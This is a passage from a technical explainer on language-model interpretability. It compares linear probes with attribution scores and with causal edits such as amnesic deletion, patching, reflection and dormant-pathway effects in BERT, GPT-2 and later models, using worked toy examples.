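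Choosing among 58 candidates is much easier than naming a word from a whole vocabulary. Position could also help, because a map that recovered only a token's position would find the right token every time. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, BERT discards much of its information about position after layer 3. Their second experiment answers the objection better. They trained the same kinds of map to find the tokens one, two and three places away, and accuracy was much lower, falling further at larger distances and in higher layers. A map that could recover a token's position could also recover its neighbour's, so position alone can't explain the 93%.

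For the attribution score, write $h_i$ for the contextual vector at position $i$ and $x_j$ for the input vector at position $j$. The share of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_i/\partial x_j \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_i/\partial x_k \rVert}.$$

An input's attribution score is the strength of the vector's response to tiny changes in that input, divided by the sum of its responses to all inputs. The median share of a vector's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, a vector's own token always contributed more than any other single token. In the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

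The linear map failed on only 7% of the last-layer vectors. So for at least 23% of the last-layer vectors, it found the right token even though another token had a larger share.

### Why 10.7% can be enough

An equal division among 58 tokens would give each of them 1.7%, so a share of 10.7% is about six times the average. To see what this means for the lookup, suppose that a vector is just a weighted sum of 58 input vectors, with a weight of 0.107 for its own token and 0.0157 for each of the 57 others. The gradient shares are then exactly these weights. If the input vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the sum and its own token's vector is

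$$\frac{0.107}{\sqrt{0.107^2 + 57 \times 0.0157^2}} \approx 0.67.$$

For every other token, it is only about 0.10, so the lookup would find the right token every time without any training. BERT's computation is far more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows that a token can be identified from a vector even if it contributes less than half of it, as long as it is easy to distinguish from the other candidates.

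The example also helps to explain why neighbouring tokens were hard to recover. Context accounts for 89% of the vector, but this is divided among 57 tokens. The nearest neighbours have larger shares than distant words in all the layers that Brunner and colleagues compared, but a map for recovering the next word still has to separate it from everything else in the vector.

A share also depends on the length of the text. On another dataset, where texts averaged 11 tokens, own-token shares were slightly larger in all layers, which Brunner and colleagues attribute to the shorter texts. A share of 10% in one study and 20% in another may therefore differ only because the texts differ in length.

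The two measurements agree better on trends than on levels. The own-token share and the lookup's success rate both fall with depth. The shares also match the reconstructions from decoder-only models in *LLM-Microscope* on which words take in the most context. By BERT's last layer, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs keep a larger share of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do.

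### Size, information and sensitivity

The lookup and the gradient score at least ranked the tokens similarly. In other cases, a larger contribution can carry less information than a smaller one. In an invented example, two vectors at "questioned" are each the sum of a piece from "questioned" itself and a piece from the subject. The probe has to tell whether the subject is "lawyer" or "lawyers".

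| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Piece from "questioned" | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Piece from the subject, if it is "lawyers" | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Piece from the subject, if it is "lawyer" | (0, −1) | (0, 3) |
| Subject's share of the summed lengths | 25% | 75% |
| Value Zeroing distance for the subject | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of the best probe | 100% | 50% |

Value Zeroing removes a token's value and measures how far the vector turns. For vector A, we compare (3, 1) with (3, 0). The cosine is $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$, so the distance is about 0.05. For vector B, we compare (1, 3) with (1, 0), and the distance is $1 - 1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.68$. Both attribution scores for the subject are far higher in B than in A, even though the subject can be identified only from A.

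Vector B's large piece could still be useful to a model. A head might add the same vector whenever any subject has appeared, so that later layers can use the fact that the verb has one. The piece would then carry information about whether there is a subject, but not about which subject it is.

More generally, we can split the piece that a queried token $q$ contributes into its average over all possible tokens and the deviation from that average:

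$$c(q) = \bar{c} + \delta(q).$$

The length of the piece depends on both $\bar{c}$ and $\delta(q)$, but a probe can learn only from $\delta(q)$, because $\bar{c}$ is the same in every example. If the second entry of vector A were ±0.01 instead of ±1, the subject's share would fall to 0.3%, but a probe could multiply that entry by 100 and still be right every time.

In a real vector, other words affect the same entries, so a probe is accurate only if the deviation is large compared with their effects. If those words shift the second entry of A by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best probe is right about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, the best probe is right about 69% of the time, even though the piece from the subject has a length of 1 in both cases.

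Gradients measure a third quantity, sensitivity to tiny changes. Suppose a layer computes an entry as $\tanh(5u)$, where $u$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Replacing "lawyer" with "lawyers" changes the entry from almost −1 to almost 1, which a probe can read perfectly. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of about 0.0009, so a gradient-based score for the subject would be close to zero. A gradient-based score can also be too high, because a vector may be very sensitive to changes of the input embedding in a direction in which no two real words differ. This sensitivity increases the gradient, but such changes never occur in a probe's data.

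The disagreement is most extreme when the queried token comes after the probed one in a decoder-only model. The causal mask prevents the later token from affecting the probed token's vector, so every attribution method that follows the computation gives the later token a score of exactly zero, even if a probe can predict it from that vector.

### Comparing the two across BERT's layers

Attribution scores and probes could measure different things and still tend to rise and fall together. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested this on the sentences with a blanked-out word, such as "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". The researchers expected a probe on the blanked-out position to do better in layers where that position took more from the cue word, here "pictures". The probed token is always the same blank symbol, so its identity can't reveal the answer.

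For each layer, they trained a probe to predict singular or plural and calculated the compression, which is higher when the labels are easier to learn from the vectors. They then calculated the rank correlation between compression and the cue's score over the layers:

| Method | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lengths of weighted values | 0.52 | 0.56 |
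| Lengths, with the old vector and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| ALTI, single layers | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

The researchers conclude that Value Zeroing identifies the layers where the model uses the cue and that gradient-based scores are unreliable for single layers. The correlations are weak evidence for either conclusion.

BERT has only twelve layers, and the researchers report that the probe's score rises steadily through them. A rank correlation with a steadily rising curve shows only whether the other score also tends to rise. Even the layer number, which contains no information about the cue word, would have a correlation of 1 with the probe's score. A correlation of 0.65 means that Value Zeroing's score for the cue tends to be higher in later layers, and −0.96 means that the gradient score falls in nearly every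 layer.

The sample is also small, with only twelve layers. If the layers were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.65 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, which easily includes the 0.52 for the lengths of weighted values. The uncertainty is probably larger, because each layer starts with the vectors of the layer below and so is far from independent of it.

Value Zeroing measures what a position takes in during one layer, while the probe measures everything that has accumulated there. Suppose information about the subject's grammatical number arrives entirely in layer 4 and stays. A perfect attribution score would be high in layer 4 and zero in all other layers. The probe would fail in layers 1 to 3 and succeed from layer 4 on. Both would be correct, yet their correlation over twelve layers would be only 0.17.

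A better comparison for Value Zeroing would be the probe's improvement from one layer to the next. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that the fine-tuned model's compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. Value Zeroing gave the cue word higher scores in the same two layers. Each rise saves about 0.08 bits per label, even though the second is about twice as large in compression. These matches are better evidence for Value Zeroing than the correlation of 0.65, although two layers are very few. Kunz and Kuhlmann's conditional gain over the previous layer would allow the comparison for all twelve layers.

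The strongly negative correlations for gradients are what we would expect if both measurements were right. In this test, the gradient methods measured how much BERT's prediction depends on the vector at the cue's position in each layer. BERT makes the prediction from the last vector at the blanked-out position alone, so the dependence on the cue's position must be zero by the last layer. As information about number moves from "pictures" to the blank, the probe at the blank should improve and the gradient at "pictures" should shrink. The correlations also don't count against Brunner and colleagues' score, which uses gradients of a contextual vector with respect to the input, not gradients of a prediction.

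### Grammatical number in speech

The French homophone experiments allow a better comparison because the probe's accuracy changes sharply at particular layers. Mohebbi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict singular or plural from the vectors at ambiguous words such as "livres", and repeated this for versions of the models with random parameters.

In the two encoder-only models, which have 24 layers, accuracy jumped in the middle layers, especially at layer 10. Value Zeroing also showed large contributions from the cue word around that layer. In Whisper-medium's encoder, which also has 24 layers, accuracy rose gradually and then jumped at layer 20, and the cue's contribution was slightly higher in layers 19 to 21. A general upward trend wouldn't make both measurements jump at the same place. This supports the idea that the classifier succeeds because of what attention brought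 in from the cue.

The classifiers were also nearly perfect on Whisper's decoder, but they did very well even when its parameters were random. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that they recognized the word itself. The decoder works with written text, where "livre" and "livres" are spelled differently, so a classifier can tell singular from plural from the word alone. Their high accuracy therefore can't confirm the decoder's attribution scores, and the researchers needed the separate test of removing the cue.

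### Decoder-only models

Apparently no one has made the same pair of measurements as Brunner and colleagues on a current decoder-only model. The 93% may not hold for such a model, because Feucht and colleagues' probes quickly became less accurate at identifying the last token of a name in Llama-2-7b. But those probes had the harder task of picking out the token from the whole vocabulary. Several studies since 2024 have compared related measurements.

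*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) compared BERT with GPT-2, a small decoder-only model from 2019. The models had to predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies containing two to six words that reveal a person's gender. According to Value Zeroing, BERT's vector at the pronoun drew mostly on the first of these cue words, while GPT-2's vector for the prediction drew mostly on the last ones.

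They checked this by changing the gender instead of removing the token's whole contribution. They ran each text again with all the gender cues switched, so that "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress". Then they copied the value of one token in one layer from the second run into the first and measured how far the probability of the correct pronoun fell. This usually gave the same order of importance as Value Zeroing.

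The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, the person's first name and surname. The surname had the higher Value Zeroing score, but replacing the first name's value had the larger effect on the pronoun. Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorized the person. This resembles vector B, where a token contributes a lot but reveals little about the property being probed. The resemblance is imperfect because the replacement test measures an effect on the prediction, not what a probe could read. The surname's vector may also contain some gender information from the first name before it.

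*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the vectors of GPT-2 Medium into a token part and a context part, and uses each to predict when the model's feed-forward step needs its full nonlinear computation rather than a linear approximation. In layer 23, the whole vector scored 0.609, the context part 0.605 and the token part 0.567, where guessing would score 0.5. The study concludes that token identity adds nothing. This is right in that the whole vector hardly beats the context part, but the token part alone still does better than guessing.

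The two parts also point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which the study interprets as a sign that context overwrites the token's identity. But a smaller token part isn't necessarily harder to read. If later layers subtract half of every token's embedding, the remaining half still identifies the token, and does so equally well if nothing else in the vector interferes. If the context part opposes each token's embedding specifically, it must also contain information about that token, since otherwise it couldn't cancel the right embedding. And if the context part is everything the layers have added, it includes what the feed-forward steps computed from the token itself. We therefore can't infer from a part's name which tokens a probe could identify from it.

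We can avoid some of these disagreements by using both methods to measure the same quantity, as DePass does when it divides a linear probe's score among the tokens. This division leaves out contributions that don't affect the distinction the probe makes, such as the large piece in vector B.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces which components of a model build up the direction that a probe reads. The researchers trained probes on layers 1 to 25 and looked for the layer where the model was still building the direction and the probe's accuracy was within 2% to 8% of its peak. They didn't select the layer by accuracy alone because, they warn, a probe may succeed in a layer only because the residual connection has preserved what much earlier layers encoded.

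The study also traces the components behind the model's output and compares them with those behind the probe's result. Some contribute only to the probe's result, some only to the output, and some to both. The researchers disable each group in turn, because a component can help a probe succeed without affecting the output.

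## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

A probe can recover a property from a vector even if no later part of the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier layers, or attention may have brought in more than the model uses. For example, an attention head that copies the meaning of "lawyers" to the vector for "questioned" may also copy the fact that the word is plural. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the vector and measure how the output changes.

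### Three ways to change a vector

In the invented two-number model, the vector at "questioned" is (2.7, −0.8) for "lawyer" and (1.3, −0.8) for "lawyers", and a probe only has to check whether the first entry is above 2. Three kinds of edit would change the singular vector as follows:

| Edit | What the researcher does | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the direction that the probe reads | (0, −0.8) |
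| Patching | Inserts the vector from the same sentence with "lawyers" | (1.3, −0.8) |
| Reflection | Moves the vector to the mirror-image point across the probe's threshold | (1.3, −0.8) |

Removing the information tests whether the model does worse without it. Patching and reflection test the more specific prediction that the model will behave as if the subject were plural.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves the vector that one part of the model produces on this text, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved vector in place of the new one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

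Reflection needs a linear probe, which chooses a label by the sign of $w\cdot h+b$. The edited vector is

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{w\cdot h+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Patching and reflection give the same result in the invented model because the two sentences differ only in number and the probe reads exactly the entry that encodes it. In a real model, patching transfers everything that differs between the two runs, while reflection changes only what the probe reads. Patching can therefore change the output when reflection doesn't.

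### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a removal test for BERT. They train a linear classifier to predict a property and then delete the directions it uses. For a classifier with a single weight vector $\theta$, the deletion is

$$h' = \left(I-\frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right)h.$$

A new classifier can often find the same property in other directions, so they repeat both steps until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common label.

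Researchers removed six properties from BERT's last-layer vectors, which have 768 dimensions. BERT uses these vectors to predict the word at each position. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of the words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in the input. As a control, the researchers deleted random directions from the vectors, as many as they had deleted to remove each property.

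| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
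| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are the clearest case of information that a probe finds but the model doesn't use. Probes recovered them far more often than the 59% that always giving the same answer would achieve, yet deleting them made BERT slightly better at predicting words. When the researchers hid the words and deleted phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the deletions did the most harm in layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use this information there and not need it later.

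Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the other four properties. The comparison with random deletion supports this for parts of speech and names, but hardly for grammatical relations, because deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the vector, whatever the directions encode. The researchers also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from deletion, but this is weak evidence because they tested only six properties and deleted very different numbers of directions. The phrase boundaries alone show that a property can be easy to decode but unimportant for the prediction.

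The results with hidden words are more relevant to information from other tokens, because BERT has to get a hidden word's part of speech from the context. Deleting the information about the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered the accuracy of predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random deletion lowered it only to 54.6%. BERT therefore seems to use the part-of-speech information it gets from the context.

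The deletion lowered BERT's accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", but only from 46.7% to 35.0% for verbs. There are few determiners and thousands of verbs, so knowing a word's part of speech narrows the candidates much more for determiners. After the deletion, BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example "and" with "rotate".

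Deletion may not remove a property completely. When the researchers deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Linear deletion leaves nonlinear traces, which later layers can turn back into a form that a linear probe can read. So if behaviour doesn't change after a deletion, the model may have recovered the information.

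### From the noun to the verb

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same method to a task that a model can't solve without the property. BERT had to fill in the verb in Wikipedia sentences, a task similar to choosing between "goes" and "go" in "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". It succeeded if it gave the correct form a higher probability. In this example, the correct form depends on "boy", and "keys" is a distractor.

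A linear probe can recover the noun's grammatical number from the noun's own vector in every layer. From the vector at the blank, the probe recovers nothing about the number at the input, then steadily more, and nearly all of it in the middle layers. Probing alone might suggest that the blank's vector contains the information BERT needs by about layer 7, and that the number information in the noun's vector remains important in every layer.

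Deleting grammatical number from the noun's vector harmed BERT's choice of verb only up to layer 8. In the layers above that, a probe can still decode the noun's number from its vector, but the choice of verb no longer depends on it. Deleting number from the blank's vector did harm only after layer 9. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the information passes from the noun to the blank in the first eight layers, mostly between layers 3 and 8.

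BERT also encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Deleting the verb directions from the noun's vector had no effect on the task, and neither did deleting the noun directions from the blank's vector. This makes it less likely that deletion harms the task simply by damaging the vectors. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together recovered the number of both almost perfectly. Deleting the directions it found from the noun's vector harmed the task, but deleting them from the blank's vector hardly affected it. A probe can therefore be highly accurate and still miss the directions that the model uses.

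To find how information about the noun reaches the blank, the researchers stopped some positions from attending to others. Blocking attention from the blank to the noun over several layers lowered accuracy by only about 10%. Blocking all attention to the noun lowered it by up to about 40%, with the largest effect when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Blocking a single layer had almost no effect. Much of the information seems to reach the blank through other words. But part of the 40% drop could have another cause, because blocking all attention to the noun hides everything about it from the rest of the sentence, including its meaning.

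### Which copies matter

If the subject's number travels through other words, their vectors must carry copies of it. Klafka and Ettinger found that the vector of every word in a simple sentence reveals the subject's number. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) builds on this finding by testing which of the copies BERT uses.

They generated 6,000 sentences such as "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter", trained linear probes on 4,000 of these sentences and tested them on 1,000. As expected, the probes recovered whether the subject was singular or plural from every word in the later layers, and from most words as soon as attention could move information between positions.

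The researchers then blanked out the verb and changed the vector of one word in one layer, either by patching in the vector from the matching sentence "These short boys definitely … the firefighter" or by reflecting the vector across the probe's threshold. They measured the effect as the total probability that BERT gave to present-tense verbs with the wrong number. Without any change, this total was close to zero, while verbs with the right number received about 80%.

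| Word whose vector was changed | Effect of patching | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| "This" | Strong in early layers | Similar, but weaker |
| "boy" | Strong in early layers | Almost none |
| Blanked-out verb | Strong in later layers | Similar, but weaker |
| "definitely" | About 5% wrong-number verbs in layers 9 and 10 | Not reported separately |
| "short", "the", "firefighter" | None | None |

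The vectors at "short" and "firefighter" carry the subject's number, but changing them had no effect. Hanna and colleagues found the same in the larger, smaller and related models they tested. They conclude that the models get the subject's number only from the subject itself and from words that agree with it. No measure of the probes' success, whether accuracy, usable information or code length, distinguished the copies that the models use from those they don't.

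The result for "boy" shows why a failed reflection is weak evidence that a model ignores information. Without the patching result, one might conclude that BERT doesn't use the information about number in the subject's own vector. The reflection may have failed because the probe found a direction that reveals number but that BERT doesn't use. Some subjects also consist of several tokens, and the probe's learned threshold may not suit each token.

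Changing "This" has a strong effect partly because the test sentence marks number twice, in "This" and in "boy". Changing either word therefore gives BERT contradictory evidence, as in "These short boy". In a sentence that started with "The", the first word would not mark number.

### When a used copy looks unused

The two studies of grammatical number seem to conflict about the role of the words between the noun and the verb. Blocking attention suggested that these words pass on much of the information about number, but changing their vectors one at a time had almost no effect. Both findings could be correct if the model has several copies of the information and doesn't need any single one.

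Suppose that a later head adds up signals from three words, each of which contributes +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The model chooses a plural verb if the total is above zero. With a plural subject, the total is 3. If a researcher reverses any one signal, the total falls to 1, and the model still chooses a plural verb. A researcher who tests the signals one at a time would therefore find that none of them matters. Reversing all three lowers the total to −3, and the model chooses a singular verb.

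A continuous measure partly solves this problem. In the example, a single reversal lowers the total from 3 to 1, which would usually lower the probability of the plural verb too. Hanna and colleagues measured probabilities, so they should have noticed copies of this kind if the effect was large enough. The small effect at "definitely" may come from such a copy.

Copies of the same information are harder to detect when one can replace another. When Lasri and colleagues deleted number from the blank's vector in a middle layer, the next layers could copy it again from the noun or other words. BERT may well have used the deleted copy if it had been left in place, but the final choice doesn't reveal this. Makelov and colleagues mention a related problem in which some parts of a model stay inactive until another part fails, then take over its role.

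Changing one copy of the information in one layer tests whether the model needs that copy, but a model can use a copy without needing it. Researchers can get closer to testing use by changing all known copies together and then restoring them one at a time. If restoring the vector at "definitely" brings back the correct verb, that copy is sufficient, even though the model can also produce the verb without it. The changes would have to cover several layers at once, because a later layer can otherwise add back information removed from an earlier one.

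### Damage to other properties

An edit can also make it look as if the model uses information that it doesn't use. Properties are often correlated in text, so directions that reveal one often reveal another. For example, a word's grammatical role is related to its position in the sentence. Deleting information about the role may also delete some information about the position, and the model may do worse only because of the lost position information.

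Elazar and colleagues tried to check whether deleting a property had also removed other information. They attached a code for the correct label to each edited vector and trained the word-prediction step to use it. If restoring the property this way returns performance to normal, its loss is enough to explain the harm. With visible words, accuracy recovered fully for the set of 12 part-of-speech labels and almost fully for the set of 45. It recovered only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting those had evidently removed other information as well.

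The check is less convincing with hidden words. Accuracy for the 12 parts of speech rose to 66.5% after the label was restored, well above the original 57.0%. The correct part of speech of a hidden word is a strong clue that BERT didn't originally have. It could make up for damage to other properties, so a full recovery doesn't rule out such damage. The additional training also helps. With visible words, training with the labels but without any deletion raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

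Edited vectors may also be unlike any the model produces on its own. In the invented model, the first entry is 2.7 for a singular subject and 1.3 for a plural one, and removal sets it to zero. A later head that followed the same rule as the probe would then treat every subject as plural, rather than treating its number as unknown. Patching a whole vector avoids this problem at the edited position, because the inserted vector comes from a real run. The combination of vectors can still be unnatural, with a plural vector at one word and singular vectors at all the others.

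### Dormant pathways

A researcher can patch a single direction in a vector and leave the rest unchanged, but Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change a model's output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three internal units, which hold $(x, 0, x)$, and it calculates the output as

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

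Only the third unit affects the output. The first contains $x$ but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with $x=1$, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in a value from a run with $x=5$, which gives (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches only the direction halfway between the first two units, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along this direction, so patching adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v=(2,2,0)$. The new vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as for an input of 5. The patch has this effect without changing the third unit, which carries the input to the output in normal runs. Because the first unit differs between the two runs, the patch raises the second unit from 0 to 2, and this changes the output.

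Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one example, Mary and John visit a store together, and the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". To do this it must avoid the repeated name, and earlier work found that it represents whether that name came first or second. The researchers patched between sentences with the names in different orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. At 100%, the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name on average.

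| What the researchers patched at the last token, in or after layer 8 | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All units inside the feed-forward step | −8% |
| One trained direction among those units | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| The whole contextual vector | 123.6% |
| One trained direction in the contextual vector | 140.7% |

Replacing everything inside the feed-forward step slightly strengthened the correct preference, so that step doesn't seem to supply the information. Yet replacing a single direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers left out the part of the direction that has no influence on the step's output. They recommend this comparison as a test for dormant pathways, because leaving out that part should make little difference if the model uses the direction.

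Feed-forward steps can have many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, this step reduces 3,072 internal numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on its output. The contextual vector doesn't go through one reduction of this kind, and the researchers consider it less prone to the problem. The direction they found there passed a similar test, with 127.5% of the preference still removed. Probes usually read contextual vectors, so the warning applies less to them than to studies of the numbers inside feed-forward steps.

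In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) mainly object that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet the definition of an illusion. They also attribute the cases found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network supports part of this objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same network can be described with rotated axes, which make the supposedly false direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in real models such a rotation would have to mix different components, which makes the alternative description less plausible. The dispute is partly about what should count as a real feature of a model, and experiments on outputs can't settle that. Whether or not the effect is called an "illusion", if changing one direction has a large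 effect on the output and changing the whole component has none, the large effect isn't enough to show that the component normally supplies the information.

### Correct readings on wrong answers

Whether the model uses the information matters most when a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, using prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another and ask for the first key's value. Filler text separates the assignments from each other and from the question, and repeats the wrong word 12 times. There were about 50 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

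With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20% of the questions correctly. In most of the other cases, it named a wrong candidate. The researchers trained a linear probe on the last-layer vectors at the final position, using half of the 800 trials. They tested it on the trials in the other half where the model had named a wrong candidate, and it found the correct value in 73.9% of them. Probes on the middle layer found it in only 8.3%, so most of the information that a probe could read at this position appeared late in the model.

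The 73.9% is the best of four results. The probe's accuracy fell to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler. In another task, where one key appears in the prompt with several values in turn and the model must return the first, the probe scored 35.4% and 12.4%. All four results are well above chance, and the model was wrong on every one of these trials. Karim and colleagues describe the correct value as "present but not used".

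To make this precise, they call the mutual information between the correct value $V$ and the vector $H$ available, and that between $V$ and the model's chosen answer $Y$ used. The share that the model uses is then

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}.$$

But the prompt contains the correct value, and by the injectivity theorem, a decoder-only model's last vector determines the prompt. Apart from rounding, the available information is therefore always the maximum, about 5.6 bits for 50 equally likely answers. So the ratio is low whenever the model often answers wrongly, whatever the cause. The probe adds evidence that much of this information is in a simple form at the end of the model.

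*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows that when a model's choice doesn't reflect the information a probe finds, it doesn't follow that the model doesn't use that information. A language model scores every candidate before it chooses the highest-scoring one, and the scores can contain information that the choice doesn't show.

In the counterexample, the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the last vector contains exactly $Z$. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z-2$, which is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always chooses 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the vector gives the correct answer on all of these errors. But anyone can also tell the correct answer from the score for answer 1, so the information has reached the output. It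 makes answer 1 more likely when that answer is correct, but not likely enough for the model to choose it.

If $R$ is the last vector and $S$ the list of candidate scores, the information lost between them is

$$I(Z;R\mid S) = H(Z\mid S)-H(Z\mid R).$$

To test whether the scores lose information from the vector, researchers should compare a decoder that receives the vector with one that receives the scores. Comparing a probe with the model's single choice doesn't measure this loss. A model like Qwen computes scores for well over 100,000 tokens from a vector of about 2,000 numbers, so the full list of scores normally determines the vector except for its overall length. Little information can therefore be missing from the full list, although more can be missing if researchers use the scores of only 50 candidates.

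Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts assign a word to each of six entities and later ask for one of these words. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, they found no advantage for the decoder that received the vector. It named the correct word 14.0% of the time, while the decoder that received the scores named it 18.1% of the time.

This is weak evidence that nothing gets lost. Picking one of the six words in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder recovered much information to compare. They had only 20 training examples for each possible word and were tested on new wording. In another of the study's experiments on the same model, a probe at a layer fixed in advance recovered the correct word on 95.3% of the model's errors. The counterexample is the stronger part of the argument because it shows what doesn't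 follow from a successful probe, however well the decoders did.

### What repairs can show

If a model ignores the correct answer in its vector, one might expect a push in the right direction to fix the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed vectors away from the answer the model had given and towards another one. The push was half as long as the vector itself. These are the numbers of wrong answers that it corrected in Pythia-1.4B at three stages of training:

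| Training step | Wrong answers | Push towards the correct answer | Push towards the probe's answer | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At the end of training, pushing towards the probe's answer repaired 64% of the errors without using the true labels. The later layers clearly respond to these directions. But at step 8,000, pushing towards the correct answer, which the researchers supplied, already repaired 80% of the errors, although pushing towards the probe's answer rarely worked. A successful repair shows that an edit can control the output, but the model may not normally use that direction.

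Counting only the wrong answers that the probe-guided push corrected also leaves out the right answers that it made wrong. Across all trials at step 8,000, the push lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

In one causal experiment, Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The result shows that the model can do the task when the value is close to the question, but not what happened to the original copy, because the repetition supplies new copies.

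They also patched vectors from prompts with random filler into prompts with the misleading word. Patching some late attention steps partly restored the correct answer's lead over the misleading one. Patching the last feed-forward step made things worse in the Qwen and Gemma models but helped slightly in the Llama model. The researchers conclude that late feed-forward steps corrupt the answer. The Qwen and Gemma results don't fit this explanation well. If the original feed-forward outputs had caused the errors, replacing them with vectors from prompts without the misleading word should have helped.

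The scores suggest that the correct value had some influence. In a separate run of the "apple" task with 256 tokens of filler, its score was on average 1.81 below that of the best wrong candidate. With a gap of that size, the model gives the correct answer about one sixth of the best wrong candidate's probability, which is a lot for one of 50 candidates. With 512 tokens, the average gap was 7.26, or a ratio of about 1 to 1,400. That is stronger evidence that the model had information it didn't use, but the probe also did much worse at that distance.

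A direct test would be to change the first assignment from "apple" to "cherry" and look only at trials where the model answers "banana" both times. If the score of "cherry" rises and the score of "apple" falls, the first value has influenced the output without determining the answer. If neither score changes but the probe's answer changes from "apple" to "cherry", "present but not used" would be a fair description.

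## What does it mean when a vector predicts tokens that have not yet been written?

In the tests with "apple" and "banana", the correct value came before the probed token in the prompt, so attention could have carried it into that token's vector. Researchers have also trained probes to predict words that come after the probed token. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask keeps those words out of the vector, and if the model is writing the text itself, they don't exist yet. Some of these probes do much better than chance, which raises the question of whether language models plan ahead.

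### No information beyond the text so far

Write $S$ for the text up to and including the probed token, $h$ for the vector there and $F$ for the text that follows. The model computes $h$ from $S$, so anyone who has the model and $S$ can calculate $h$. Once we know $S$, the vector can't reduce our uncertainty about $F$ any further:

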